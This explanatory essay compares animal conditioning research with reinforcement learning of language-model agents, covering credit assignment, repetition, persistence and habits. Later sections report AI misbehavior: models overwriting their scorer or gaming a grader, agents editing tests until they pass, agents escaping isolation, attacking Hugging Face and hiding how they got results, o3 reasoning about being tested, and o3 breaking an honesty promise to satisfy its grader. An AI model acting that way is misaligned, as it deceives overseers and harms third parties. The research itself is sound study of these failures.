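A critic that keeps learning from final results has some protection against an agent that finds a way to look successful without succeeding. The agent's attempts will fail, and the critic can learn to stop raising its estimate. The chips had the same protection, since they were worth only what the machine gave for them. A frozen judge has none, because it can't learn from the failed attempts.

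### Three ways to credit steps

Researchers published several methods in 2026 for turning a final result into credit for individual steps. One of these, SCALE, by Liu and colleagues, gives the critic a second output, the probability p that the agent will eventually complete the task, and credits each step with the change in p. This credit has the form of a potential-based bonus with a learned potential. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much later changes count. At 0, a step gets credit only for the immediate change in p. At 1, it gets the final outcome minus the value of p estimated before the step, so errors in later estimates cancel out.

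SCALE also gives the added credit a weight of zero if the success estimates in a batch are no better than guessing the average success rate for every attempt. Training then falls back on the ordinary critic. Across five sets of agent tasks, SCALE beat the alternatives in most settings, by up to 4.1 percentage points.

Tan and colleagues use hindsight instead of a critic. They show the agent's own model the successful final state and have it estimate how probable each earlier action was, given that outcome. Actions rated more probable than the attempt's average get extra credit on top of the usual uniform share. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO completed 66.1% of the simulated shop tasks and 77.6% of the household tasks. Hindsight credit raised these rates to 73.8% and 91.4%, and spreading credit over neighboring steps raised the household rate further, to 96.9%.

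The method may give credit to incidental behavior. Ideally, it would compare an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome, but to save computation it compares the action with the others in the same attempt. A routine step such as re-reading a file may look probable whatever the outcome, so it could earn extra credit for being predictable. The method also removes negative hindsight credit in successful attempts, so a useless step there still gets its full uniform share. Still, Tan and colleagues report that their agents became more concise.

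*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gets the signal from notes the agent writes for itself. When a long search fills the context, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. In successful attempts, the cited turns get extra credit. The program then compares attempts at the same question. It increases the bonus if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, and removes the bonus if a failed attempt cites one too. It increases the penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a similar turn. On difficult search questions, the method beat the best alternative by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so these gains amount to about seven and five questions.

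Yin and colleagues were aware that an agent might cite every turn. Giving extra credit only for successes also causes a subtler problem, because it disrupts the cancellation that protects against useless habits. In the earlier example, the agent re-reads a file 30% of the time and passes 40% of the time either way. If re-reading gets a 50% bonus in successful attempts and no extra penalty in failed ones, the total push toward re-reading over 100 attempts rises from 0 to +2.52, the same as if re-reading raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. The comparison between attempts should remove most of this bias, because an agent that habitually cites its re-reading will also cite it in failed attempts. It can't remove all of it, because the failures in a small group may happen not to cite the turn.

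The gains show that uniform credit can be improved on, at least in small models. They aren't comparable, because Tan and colleagues measured improvement over GRPO, while Yin and colleagues measured it over the best other method they tested. A higher success rate also doesn't show that useless steps became rarer.

### Would an agent run tests just to see them pass?

*On the origin of the reward function* distinguishes *ends*, which have value in themselves, from *means*, which are useful only for reaching an end. For a hungry chimpanzee, food is an end, and a poker chip begins as a means of getting it. The article treats conditioned reinforcement as a possible source of new ends. Applied to coding agents, the idea predicts that an agent trained for long enough will come to seek passing tests for their own sake.

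In GRPO with an accurate final grader, a passing test probably does not itself strengthen the behavior that produced it, because the algorithm has no step at which that could happen. Such strengthening is more plausible for agents trained with a critic or a process reward model that rates an attempt more highly whenever a passing test appears, and close to certain for an agent that earns a bonus for each passing run.

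Behavior that looks like the effect of a conditioned reinforcer could still develop under GRPO without one, if the agent starts using a helpful behavior where it doesn't help. For example, making tests pass usually helps to fix the bug, but the agent might also edit a faulty test until it passes. Song and colleagues' agents may have been doing this when they kept writing and altering tests until they ran out of budget. The final reward can't have reinforced continuing to the limit, since those attempts received no reward.

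A visible result can also earn the reward directly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model could overwrite the program that scored it. It eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts, while solving only 1.2% of the problems. In another experiment, the grader was a language model that tended to approve answers that opened like careful reasoning, and eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In both cases the display of success earned the actual reward, so neither shows that a display had become rewarding by association.

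Repeated checking doesn't prove that a signal has become rewarding. In *Checking responses of goal- and sign-trackers are differentially affected by threat*, rats could press a lever to light a cue that showed which of the other levers currently worked. They checked more when wrong choices brought shocks. After the shocks stopped, goal-trackers soon checked less, but sign-trackers continued at a high rate. The sign-trackers might have wanted the information, found the cue rewarding, or kept checking from habit. If a coding agent reruns a reliable test that has already passed on unchanged code, it learns nothing from the result, but habit is still a good explanation for the rerun.

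Three changes to the agent's situation would help to separate these possibilities:

| Change | If tests are a tool | If passing tests are rewarding | If testing is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent must submit the same code whatever the result | Testing stops | Testing continues | Testing continues |
| One command reports only passes, another only failures | No preference | Prefers the command that reports passes | No clear preference |
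| A new command prints a passing message but tests nothing | Little use | Use grows during training | Little use |

The first change needs clear instructions, so that an agent using tests as a tool knows that the result can't matter. The second is modeled on observing responses. If the agent knows that no output from a command means the opposite of the result it reports, both commands are equally informative, and only an agent drawn to good news has a reason to prefer one.

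The new command is the most informative of the three because the agent has no old habit of using it. It corresponds to the new levers in the experiment with preconditioned cues. For comparison, researchers would need a second new command that prints a neutral message. Neither command should affect the files or the reward, and the agent should use both equally often at the start. As with re-reading, researchers could train several copies to rule out drift. They could then repeat the training but exclude the choice to use either command from the updates, to check whether a preference spreads from ordinary testing. If a preference for the passing message appeared in the first training but not the second, something in the training method would be crediting the display directly, which an accurate grader and plain GRPO should not do.

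## Repetition, loss of variety and persistence

Animals that can earn food in many ways often settle on one. If coding agents do the same, any useless step in their routine becomes hard to remove, because training can't compare attempts with and without it. Animal researchers have also found that habits last longer after rewards stop if those rewards were irregular, and that old habits return when newer ones stop being rewarded. Outcome-only training produces a similar loss of variety, but agents seem to persist in failing behavior for a different reason.

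### Seventy ways to earn food

In *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, Schwartz (1980) gave 12 pigeons two keys and a five-by-five grid of lights. A peck on one key moved the light down one position, and a peck on the other moved it one position across. To get food, a bird had to move the light from the top left corner to the bottom right, which took four pecks on each key in any order. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. Seventy sequences meet this rule, but each bird developed one that dominated its behavior.

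Most birds pecked one key four times and then the other four times, which may be the easiest way to avoid a fifth peck on either key. The task was harder than it looks, since about a third of trials still ended without food after 40 sessions. So the birds' routines were probably not arbitrary, although their choice of starting key may have been.

In seven experiments with 115 students, Schwartz (1982, *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*) again gave rewards for pressing each of two keys four times, in any order. The students also settled into fixed sequences, except when he told them to find the rule behind the rewards. But students who had already earned rewards for successful sequences were worse at finding a rule afterward than students who hadn't.

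### Rewarding variety

Schwartz then tried to make pigeons vary their pecking sequences. In *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement* (1982), a sequence earned food only if it had four pecks on each key and differed from the one before. No bird used more than a few sequences or earned more than half of the available food.

Page and Neuringer found the reason in 1985. A random series of eight pecks has only a 27% chance of containing four on each key, so a bird that varied freely would usually lose its food. When they dropped the four-per-key requirement and required only that each series differ from the last, the pigeons earned food on more than 90% of trials. In a control condition, the same birds got food on the same trials as before, whatever they pecked. Their series varied less, so the timing of the food can't explain the variety.

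Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, doubt that reward strengthens variety itself. A sequence that has just earned food can't earn it again right away, so it weakens, while neglected sequences become more likely to earn food. Over many trials, this cycle could keep behavior varied without the bird learning to vary. They also point out that delaying food disrupts a sequence that a bird must repeat but usually has little effect on how much a bird varies when variety is required. On either account, behavior stays varied because repeating a recent sequence goes unrewarded. When Schwartz required variety from students, they varied as little as the rule allowed.

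Outcome-only training does not penalize repetition. A correct fix earns the same reward whether one of the eight attempts in a group uses it or all eight do.

### Why the more common solution wins

Suppose the bug-fixing agent can check for an empty file before reading it, or catch the error afterward. Both fixes pass the hidden tests, and a third approach fails. The agent starts by choosing the check 40% of the time, the catch 20% and the failing approach 40%. By the earlier formula, q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀), the average pushes toward the two fixes are

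check: 0.4 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.16

catch: 0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.08

Both fixes gain at the expense of the failing approach, but the check gains twice as much because the agent tries it twice as often. If one adjustable number controls each option and every update is small, the average course of training is:

| Success rate | Check | Catch | Failing approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 40% | 20% | 40% |
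| 95% | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 99% | 88% | 11% | 1% |

The fixes are equally good, but the check goes from being twice as common as the catch to eight times as common. If they had started out equally common, training would favor neither on average, but any lead that one gained by chance would tend to grow. Copies of the agent could therefore settle on different fixes, much as Schwartz's pigeons settled on different sequences.

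This also qualifies the earlier result that useless steps get no push on average. That example had only two options, which led to success equally often. Suppose instead that the agent re-reads the settings file 40% of the time, carries on 20% of the time and gives up 40% of the time. The numbers are the same as for the two fixes, so re-reading rises to 77%, although carrying on would have succeeded just as often. Re-reading rises this far because it is better than giving up and started out more common than carrying on. If carrying on had started with the lead, its lead would have grown in the same way. Training can thus make an incidental habit more common without any luck or grading mistakes, if the habit is already the most common harmless option. The effect fades as failures become rare, and its size could be quite different in a real network, where options share weights.

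Researchers usually measure the variety of a model's output by its *entropy*,

H = −Σ π(a | s)·log π(a | s)

With logarithms to base 2, a pigeon that used all 70 sequences equally would have an entropy of 6.1 bits, and a pigeon that used only one would have an entropy of zero. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that under simplifying assumptions

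change in H ∝ −average of π(a | s)·A(s, a)·L(s, a)

where A is the advantage and L is how far the option's log-probability lies above the average. Rewarding a common option lowers entropy, and rewarding a rare one raises it. Penalties have the opposite effects. A model whose favorite answers are usually right will therefore become less varied as it trains.

### The Echo Trap

The best-known case in agents comes from *RAGEN* (2025), in which Wang, Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen models, mostly with 0.5 billion parameters, on four tasks. In one task, the model chose between Phoenix, an option that always gave a reward of 0.15, and Dragon, which gave a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. Before training, the model gave varied reasons based on what the two names might symbolize. After 150 rounds of training, nearly all its answers were versions of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon",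 with no reason given. Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*. Training strengthens reasoning that has led to reward until the model repeats it almost word for word, and performance often collapses later.

Dragon gives a higher average reward, so the choice was right and only the reasoning had narrowed. The Dragon task takes a single turn, so these transcripts provide little evidence about long tasks. The evidence for tasks with several turns is mostly in the training curves. In a game of crossing a slippery frozen lake, the rewards within each group became much more alike around step 40, and the average reward collapsed around step 90. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards prevented this collapse. No collapse occurred in the simulated online shop. The collapses came with sudden jumps in update size, so some of the damage was probably due to numerical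 instability, which has no parallel in Schwartz's pigeons.

Entropy measures can also fail to detect a loss of variety. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes *template collapse*, in which a model's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but hardly depends on the task. An example would be a coding agent that wrote differently worded but equally generic to-do lists for every bug. The researchers tested for this by checking whether each piece of reasoning was most probable given its own task or given another task in the same batch. Measures of this kind correlated positively with final performance (0.39 for one of them), while entropy measures correlated weakly and negatively with it.

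Other experiments suggest that the loss of variety is common but avoidable. Petrenko and colleagues found that methods that lost entropy early did significantly worse on AppWorld, a set of agent tasks. They describe a familiar pattern in which training makes a model more likely to succeed on a single try but less likely to succeed at least once in many tries, because the training neglects correct solutions that were already less common. *UloRL* (2025) traces much of the entropy loss to further training on tokens the model has already mastered in successful attempts. When the researchers left these tokens out of training, entropy rose instead of falling. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the relation between the two depends heavily on the task.

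Developers can add an entropy bonus, the nearest equivalent to Page and Neuringer's procedure, but it rewards varied wording as readily as varied solutions. The RAGEN models were trained with a small entropy bonus and still fell into the Echo Trap.

### Persistence after irregular reward

Habits rewarded only occasionally usually take longer to extinguish than habits rewarded every time. *Avian Emotions* describes this *partial reinforcement extinction effect* as widespread across species and conditions. It also occurs in children, including those who learned a rule for a sequence of responses in *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children*.

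| Reward during learning | Correct while learning | Correct after reward stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Every correct response | 75% | 51% |
| Only some correct responses | 66% | 59% |

One explanation, given in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, is that irregular reward makes it harder to notice that rewards have stopped. A single unrewarded press is surprising if every earlier press was rewarded, but if one press in ten was rewarded at random, a run of 29 unrewarded presses still has about a 5% chance of occurring while the feeder is working. Another explanation, which *Avian Emotions* applies to trials close together in time, is that the animal has learned to respond just after going unrewarded, because the next response was sometimes rewarded.

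The average update in outcome-only training implies nearly the opposite, that regular reward should make a habit harder to train away. The update depends on how common the habit is now and how much it now affects success, so the earlier pattern of reward matters only through how common it made the habit. Suppose a habit that always helped has reached 99%, while one that helped irregularly has reached 80%, and both then begin to do the same amount of harm. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.0099 for the first habit and 0.16 for the second, so the push against the regularly rewarded habit starts out about 16 times weaker.

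An agent could still learn to persist. If a command sometimes fails because of an unreliable network and works on the second try, repeating it after a failure raises the chance of success, and training will strengthen the repetition. This is close to the explanation that animals persist because they have learned to respond after going unrewarded. We would expect agents trained with unreliable tools to repeat failed commands more often than agents trained with reliable ones, even when the failure is permanent.

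### Repeating what has just failed

Agents repeat themselves. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its attempts. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. Such steps occurred in 44 of 134 household tasks (30 of the 44 failed), 64 of 100 map-reading tasks (61 failed) and 51 of 100 cooking tasks (44 failed). Repetition may have caused some of these failures, but an agent is also more likely to repeat itself when it is stuck. Weaker models seem to repeat themselves more. *SciAgentGym* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 16.55 tool calls on scientific problems and got 23.4% right, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and got 41.3% right.

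These counts don't measure how often repetition had paid off in training, so they can't be used to test for an effect of irregular reward. There is also evidence that repetition depends on how far ahead an agent plans. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call in 30% to 45% of tasks from two sets of questions when it planned one step at a time, but in only 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned further ahead. The model was the same in both cases, so its training alone can't explain the difference.

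Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied why agents repeat failed commands, using six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Agents normally see their failed command and the error message before they choose the next action. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterward. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgment removed little of this increase. About 83% of it came from having the command in the text, because the models tended to copy it. Replacing the command with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the command didn't help.

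Much of the models' apparent persistence may therefore be copying, at least in models this small. This persistence is also the opposite of what Schwartz saw in pigeons and students, whose sequences became more varied when he stopped rewarding them. In a later experiment by Neuringer and colleagues, rats mostly kept to their most common sequences after rewards stopped but occasionally tried very different ones.

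### Old habits that come back

When a newer behavior stops paying, an animal may return to one it had given up. Psychologists call this *resurgence*. *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* describes the usual test, which has three stages:

| Stage | Left lever | Right lever | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays | Doesn't pay | The rat presses left |
| 2 | Doesn't pay | Pays | The rat switches to the right |
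| 3 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | The rat presses left again for a while |

Resurgence matters in therapy because a child who has learned to ask for attention instead of hitting may start hitting again when adults respond to fewer requests. According to the same article, in one set of results, resurgence followed as many as 76% of such reductions in reward. *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* (Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that resurgence is weaker if the animal has already experienced sessions in which the newer behavior isn't rewarded. Old behavior can also return simply because time has passed, which *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) distinguishes from resurgence.

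We should expect something similar in agents, because training usually makes an old habit rare without erasing it. Suppose the bug-fixing agent once edited files with shell commands and then learned to use an editing tool. It now chooses the tool 95% of the time, shell commands 4% and anything else 1%. If the tool breaks and the agent rules it out, shell commands make up 4 of the remaining 5 percentage points, so the agent chooses them 80% of the time. This can happen without any change to the weights, but only if the agent rules the tool out, and Gumaan's models tended to repeat what had failed.

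Falling back on shell commands would also be sensible, so it wouldn't show that the agent's history mattered. To show that, researchers would need to compare the agent with a similar one that had never learned to edit files with shell commands. The measurements above count repeats of a current action rather than returns to an earlier one, so they provide no evidence of resurgence.

### Why failure doesn't extinguish an agent's habits

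Extinction works in animals because they keep learning when a behavior stops being rewarded, even if no other behavior is rewarded. In group-relative training, another behavior must be rewarded for extinction to work, because reward has no effect when every attempt at a task fails. The *RAGEN-2* experiments confirm that the reward-based part of the update nearly vanishes when rewards hardly differ. Other parts remain, such as an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but they don't depend on whether a habit still works.

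Even this kind of learning usually stops after release, because developers normally freeze a model's weights before people use it. If the released bug-fixing agent reruns passed tests in 30% of its tasks, it should still do so in about 30% of similar tasks a month later, however little the reruns achieve. Vestigial behavior that stopped being useful during training should persist in the same way. Retraining, new instructions or, in some agents, notes kept from earlier tasks can change these habits, but failure alone doesn't weaken them.

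During a task, an agent learns from a failure through the text in its context. Gumaan showed this by deleting the failed attempt and letting the model try again. Exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake.

With the record in place, more capable agents often do change course, especially with a prompt. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) ran a coding agent 1,350 times on 90 bug-fixing tasks, usually with a monitor that stepped in when the agent seemed stuck. When the monitor correctly detected that the agent had spent several steps on an unproductive approach, the agent made a real change in 62% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of help. A short reminder worked best overall. But the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without the monitor, so giving up a failing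 approach often didn't lead them to one that worked.

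## How language-model agents differ from laboratory animals

Reinforcement learning grew partly out of animal psychology, and some findings about rats and pigeons carry over to AI agents. Others may not, because training programs keep a perfect record of what an agent did, and the agent starts with habits from human text. Some agents also reason about how they will be scored, which no theory of accidental reinforcement predicts.

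### A shared ancestry

Thorndike concluded from his cats that satisfying results strengthen the actions that produce them, and reinforcement learning programs implement much the same idea. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise. In their model, each signal's strength changes according to the difference between the actual reward and the reward that all the signals together predicted. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this model from whole trials to the moments within a trial, which led to the temporal-difference error.

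In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys' brains. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped. The temporal-difference error behaves the same way.

This match is good evidence that brains compute something like a prediction error. It supports comparing animals with agents trained with a critic, but it is much weaker evidence about agents trained with GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO is closer to the 1972 model, in which one error per trial changes the associative strength of every signal present. The match also doesn't show which behavior a prediction error will strengthen. That depends on what traces of past behavior remain and on what the learner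 already tends to do, and animals and models differ in both.

### A perfect record

An animal can't strengthen a response unless some trace of it lasts until the reward, but a training program stores every token and calculates the update for step 3 from the same text the agent saw at step 3. When every step also gets equal credit for the outcome, useless habits needn't cluster near the end of a task, though they should in an animal with a steep delay gradient.

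Signals that bridge the delay between an action and its reward, like the colors that helped Grice's rats, should also matter less for language-model agents. A similar marker in a coding task would not help the training program credit the decisive edit, because the program already has a record of that edit.

A rat that gets a late pellet has to remember what it did and work out which action produced the pellet. For an agent, a full record of its steps solves only the memory problem. Working out which steps mattered still requires comparison with other attempts, and longer tasks need many more attempts. Long tasks should therefore still make learning harder for agents, though because of noise rather than forgetting. More attempts reduce that noise, whereas more trials may not help an animal if its memory trace is gone by the time the reward arrives.

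The agent can also lose information during a task, even though the training program doesn't. If a summary has replaced the early part of the agent's text, reading the settings file again at step 41 may be the only way to recover its contents. Re-reading is then useful, so an observer who counts it as incidental will overestimate how many useless habits the agent has.

### One box or thousands of tasks

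A rat in a delay experiment usually has the same levers and food tray in every session, so a coincidence has hundreds of chances to recur. Mehta and colleagues trained their agent on 1,700 tasks. Suppose re-reading a file raises the pass rate on one of them by 20 percentage points, because the pause gives an unreliable program time to start. If all tasks count equally, this adds only about 0.01 points to the average benefit of re-reading files. If a quirk of the harness meant that re-reading raised the pass rate by one point on every task, it would add about 85 times as much.

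Training on varied tasks should make an agent less likely to develop arbitrary superstitions than an animal trained in a single box. The agent could still learn a habit for one unusual task if it can recognize that task, but the habit would rarely appear in other tasks.

Training on more tasks doesn't remove a habit that is rewarded on all of them. A model's training tasks usually share a harness, a set of tools and a kind of grader, much as a laboratory animal's trials share a box. If the harness corrects the same malformed command on every task, adding tasks won't teach the model to write the command properly. Variety doesn't remove random drift in a general tendency either, because drift depends mainly on the number of attempts. Over ten thousand attempts, chance can shift the tendency about as much whether the attempts cover ten tasks or a thousand.

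The mixture of tasks can also change a model's behavior because different tasks are best solved in different ways. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had learned more than one style of reasoning and were then trained on two kinds of algebra problem, evaluation and inversion, mixed 50–50, 75–25 or 90–10. Accuracy became nearly perfect with every mixture. The share of answers that used forward reasoning closely matched the share of evaluation problems, because the models had learned in training which style suited each kind of problem.

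If many training tasks involve files that change, agents could also re-read more often because re-reading is useful in those tasks. Researchers would have to count re-reading separately for each kind of task before concluding that training had strengthened a useless habit.

### Instinct and pretraining

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, ran a company that trained animals for exhibits and advertising. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases in which the animals did not behave as conditioning theory predicted.

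| Animal | What earned food | What the animal did |
|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | Putting two coins in a metal box | Rubbed the coins together and dipped them into the box without letting go |
| Pig | Carrying wooden coins to a large piggy bank | Dropped the coins on the way, rooted at them and tossed them in the air |
| Chicken | Pecking a plastic capsule off a slide | Dragged the capsule into the cage and pounded it on the floor |
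| Chicken | Standing on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds | Scratched the platform |

The scratching could be explained as a superstition because standing still would have earned the same food. In a later exhibit based on this habit, a chicken could make more than 10,000 unnecessary responses in a three-hour day. The other habits are harder to explain as superstitions because they delayed or prevented food. The raccoon rubbed its coins more and more, although rubbing earned nothing. The pigs worked well at first, then slowed down over weeks or months, until one needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough to eat. Making the animals hungrier made the problem worse.

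Each habit resembles how the species gets food in the wild, such as rooting in pigs. Learned behavior gradually gives way to instinctive behavior, a pattern Breland and Breland called *instinctive drift*. In recollections reproduced by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland Bailey said that behavior analysts, including Skinner at first, thought the couple were abandoning the field.

"The Misbehavior of Organisms" has no control groups or session records, and it describes only a selection of a larger number of failures, so it can't show how common instinctive drift is. It does report that about 20% of the chickens failed at the capsule task and that the problem appeared in pig after pig. The shared habits of Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons also suggest that an animal's existing repertoire matters.

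A language model gets its initial repertoire from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training text contained. It included math problems with solutions in three recognizable formats, two in code and one in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The models quickly settled on a single format, usually the one that had been most accurate at the start.

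Two of the models, pretrained on only the two code formats, show how much earlier exposure can matter. One initially used the less accurate format in 62% of its answers and the more accurate one in 28%, and training moved it to the more accurate one. The other model's pretraining data had twice as much text in the less accurate format. It started with a similar mixture, but training moved it almost entirely to the less accurate format, and its overall accuracy fell.

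This is the closest parallel to instinctive drift, but it isn't very close. The pigs mastered their task and then lost the skill, while this model went straight to the worse format. The average update should favor the format that earns more reward, so something else must have interfered, such as noise or errors by the PPO critic. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a training failure, and most of their runs didn't show it. A habit that keeps growing even as it reduces reward should therefore be much rarer in outcome-only training than among the Brelands' animals.

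A model's initial repertoire should matter more when the alternative behaviors earn the same reward. Another model mixed two kinds of quotation mark in its code comments, then settled on one during reinforcement learning, although the choice could not affect whether the answer was right. One model is not enough to tell whether that kind won by luck, because it was more common to begin with, or because it accompanied some useful behavior that spread.

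A model's current behavior is also an imperfect guide to its readiness to learn. Mao and colleagues found two saved copies of a model that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After training that rewarded correct answers, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A model's repertoire also affects how it exploits graders. Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama model resisted learning to cheat even after researchers had primed it to cheat, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

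Developers can change a model's repertoire before reinforcement learning starts, which the Brelands could not do with their pigs. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) studied small models that could reliably carry out every step of a task. Some failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward. After training on a modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps, they made large gains from reinforcement learning. Researchers could also test where a useless habit comes from by pretraining two models on text that differs only in how often the habit appears.

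### Rules people give themselves

In 1966 Skinner introduced the term *rule-governed behavior* for behavior that follows a rule or instruction instead of being shaped directly by its consequences. People learn such behavior faster, according to *Follow, Flex, and Flout*, and it suits situations where the consequences are remote or complex. *The Polish adaptation of the measurements of rule-governed behaviors* gives the example of studying for a diploma. A student doesn't need an immediate reward for each hour of study, because the rule connects studying with the diploma. Delay gradients measured in rats may therefore predict little about the behavior of people who can put the connection into words.

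Rules also have a drawback. Catania, Matthews and Shimoff (1982), in *Instructed Versus Shaped Human Verbal Behavior*, had students press two buttons for points worth money. One button gave points after an unpredictable number of presses, so fast pressing earned more. The other gave points at unpredictable times, so fast pressing earned little extra. During breaks, the students completed sentences about how to earn points with each button. Some students earned extra points for guesses that came closer to a statement the researchers had chosen, such as "press slowly" for the button where fast pressing earned more.

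Students whose guesses the researchers had successfully shaped in this way pressed at the speed they had described, even when it was the wrong speed for the button. When the researchers told students what to write, their pressing matched what they had written less consistently. The systematic review *The rule-based insensitivity effect* uses that name for cases where people keep following a rule and respond less to other consequences of their behavior. A rule can keep influencing people even after it stops being accurate.

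Written reasoning could have a similar effect in models. Suppose the bug-fixing agent writes at step 3 that it must run every test three times. The sentence stays in its context and may prompt 20 useless test runs. If training makes the sentence more common, whether by luck or for some other reason, those test runs become more common too. A rule can also persist because the agent never tries anything else. A student who always presses slowly never finds out that pressing fast earns more. Similarly, if an agent follows its rule in every attempt, training has no attempts without the rule to compare against.

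But written reasoning doesn't always control what a model does, as Yu and colleagues found on many of their tasks. Training should also weaken a rule that lowers reward, whatever reasons the agent writes down, as long as some attempts break the rule. So we should expect this kind of insensitivity mostly within a single task, where the weights don't change, and after release.

### Reasoning about the grader

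In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for the evaluator METR and the research organization Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Most of those 700 had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, and less at stealing answers.

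The agents also worked hard to hide how they had obtained their results, because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts. Much of this work was useless. The agents were looking for new ways to get a score they had not yet received, guided by a mistaken theory, which makes them more like the students who followed a false rule than like Skinner's superstitious pigeons.

The incident doesn't show what kind of training produces such conduct, because the investigation didn't cover that question. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts and warn that some errors probably remain.

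There is better evidence that reasoning about scoring can increase during reinforcement learning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) define *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes. They studied part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. In tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of attempts in which it mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no such tasks. Metagaming also increased in cases where the reasoning as a whole did not get longer. The model was sometimes wrong about what would earn reward.

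The formula for the average push may explain the increase. If thinking about what hidden tests might check helps an agent meet a requirement it would have missed, the thinking raises the chance of reward and training strengthens it. Such thinking can help on many kinds of task, so training on varied tasks should favor it. The increase would then be an effect of contingency, which a theory of accidental strengthening leaves out. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this part of training, so the benefit, if there was one, probably didn't come from cheating.

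Metagaming also makes useless behavior harder to interpret. The bug-fixing agent might repeat a passed test because it reasons that someone will read the transcript and reward signs of care. If only the hidden tests count, the repetition achieves nothing, but it comes from a false belief rather than a lucky coincidence. Researchers can't distinguish these causes by counting repeated tests.

Written metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent. Models can take a grader into account without writing about it, so this figure is a minimum.

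### Habits or the pursuit of reward?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model habits or makes it pursue reward. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained models do not generally aim for reward, and that reward instead strengthens the processing that led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a bin, its network is probably representing trash and bins at that moment, so training strengthens its tendency to find trash and put it in bins. Training can strengthen the thought "this will earn me a reward" only if the model already has that thought. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people mostly pursue other things.

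Critics replied that the argument covers only a narrow class of learning programs and doesn't fit language models. By the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already read a lot about rewards, tests and people who try to beat them. It can therefore reason about reward from the start, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Since 2022, Turner has accepted that pretraining makes this possible and has come to consider the pursuit of reward more likely. But Turner still distinguishes pursuing reward from most observed cheating, in which a model finds an unintended way to pass a test without seeking reward for its own sake.

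A model that tries to do its task well and one that tries to satisfy its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

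| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

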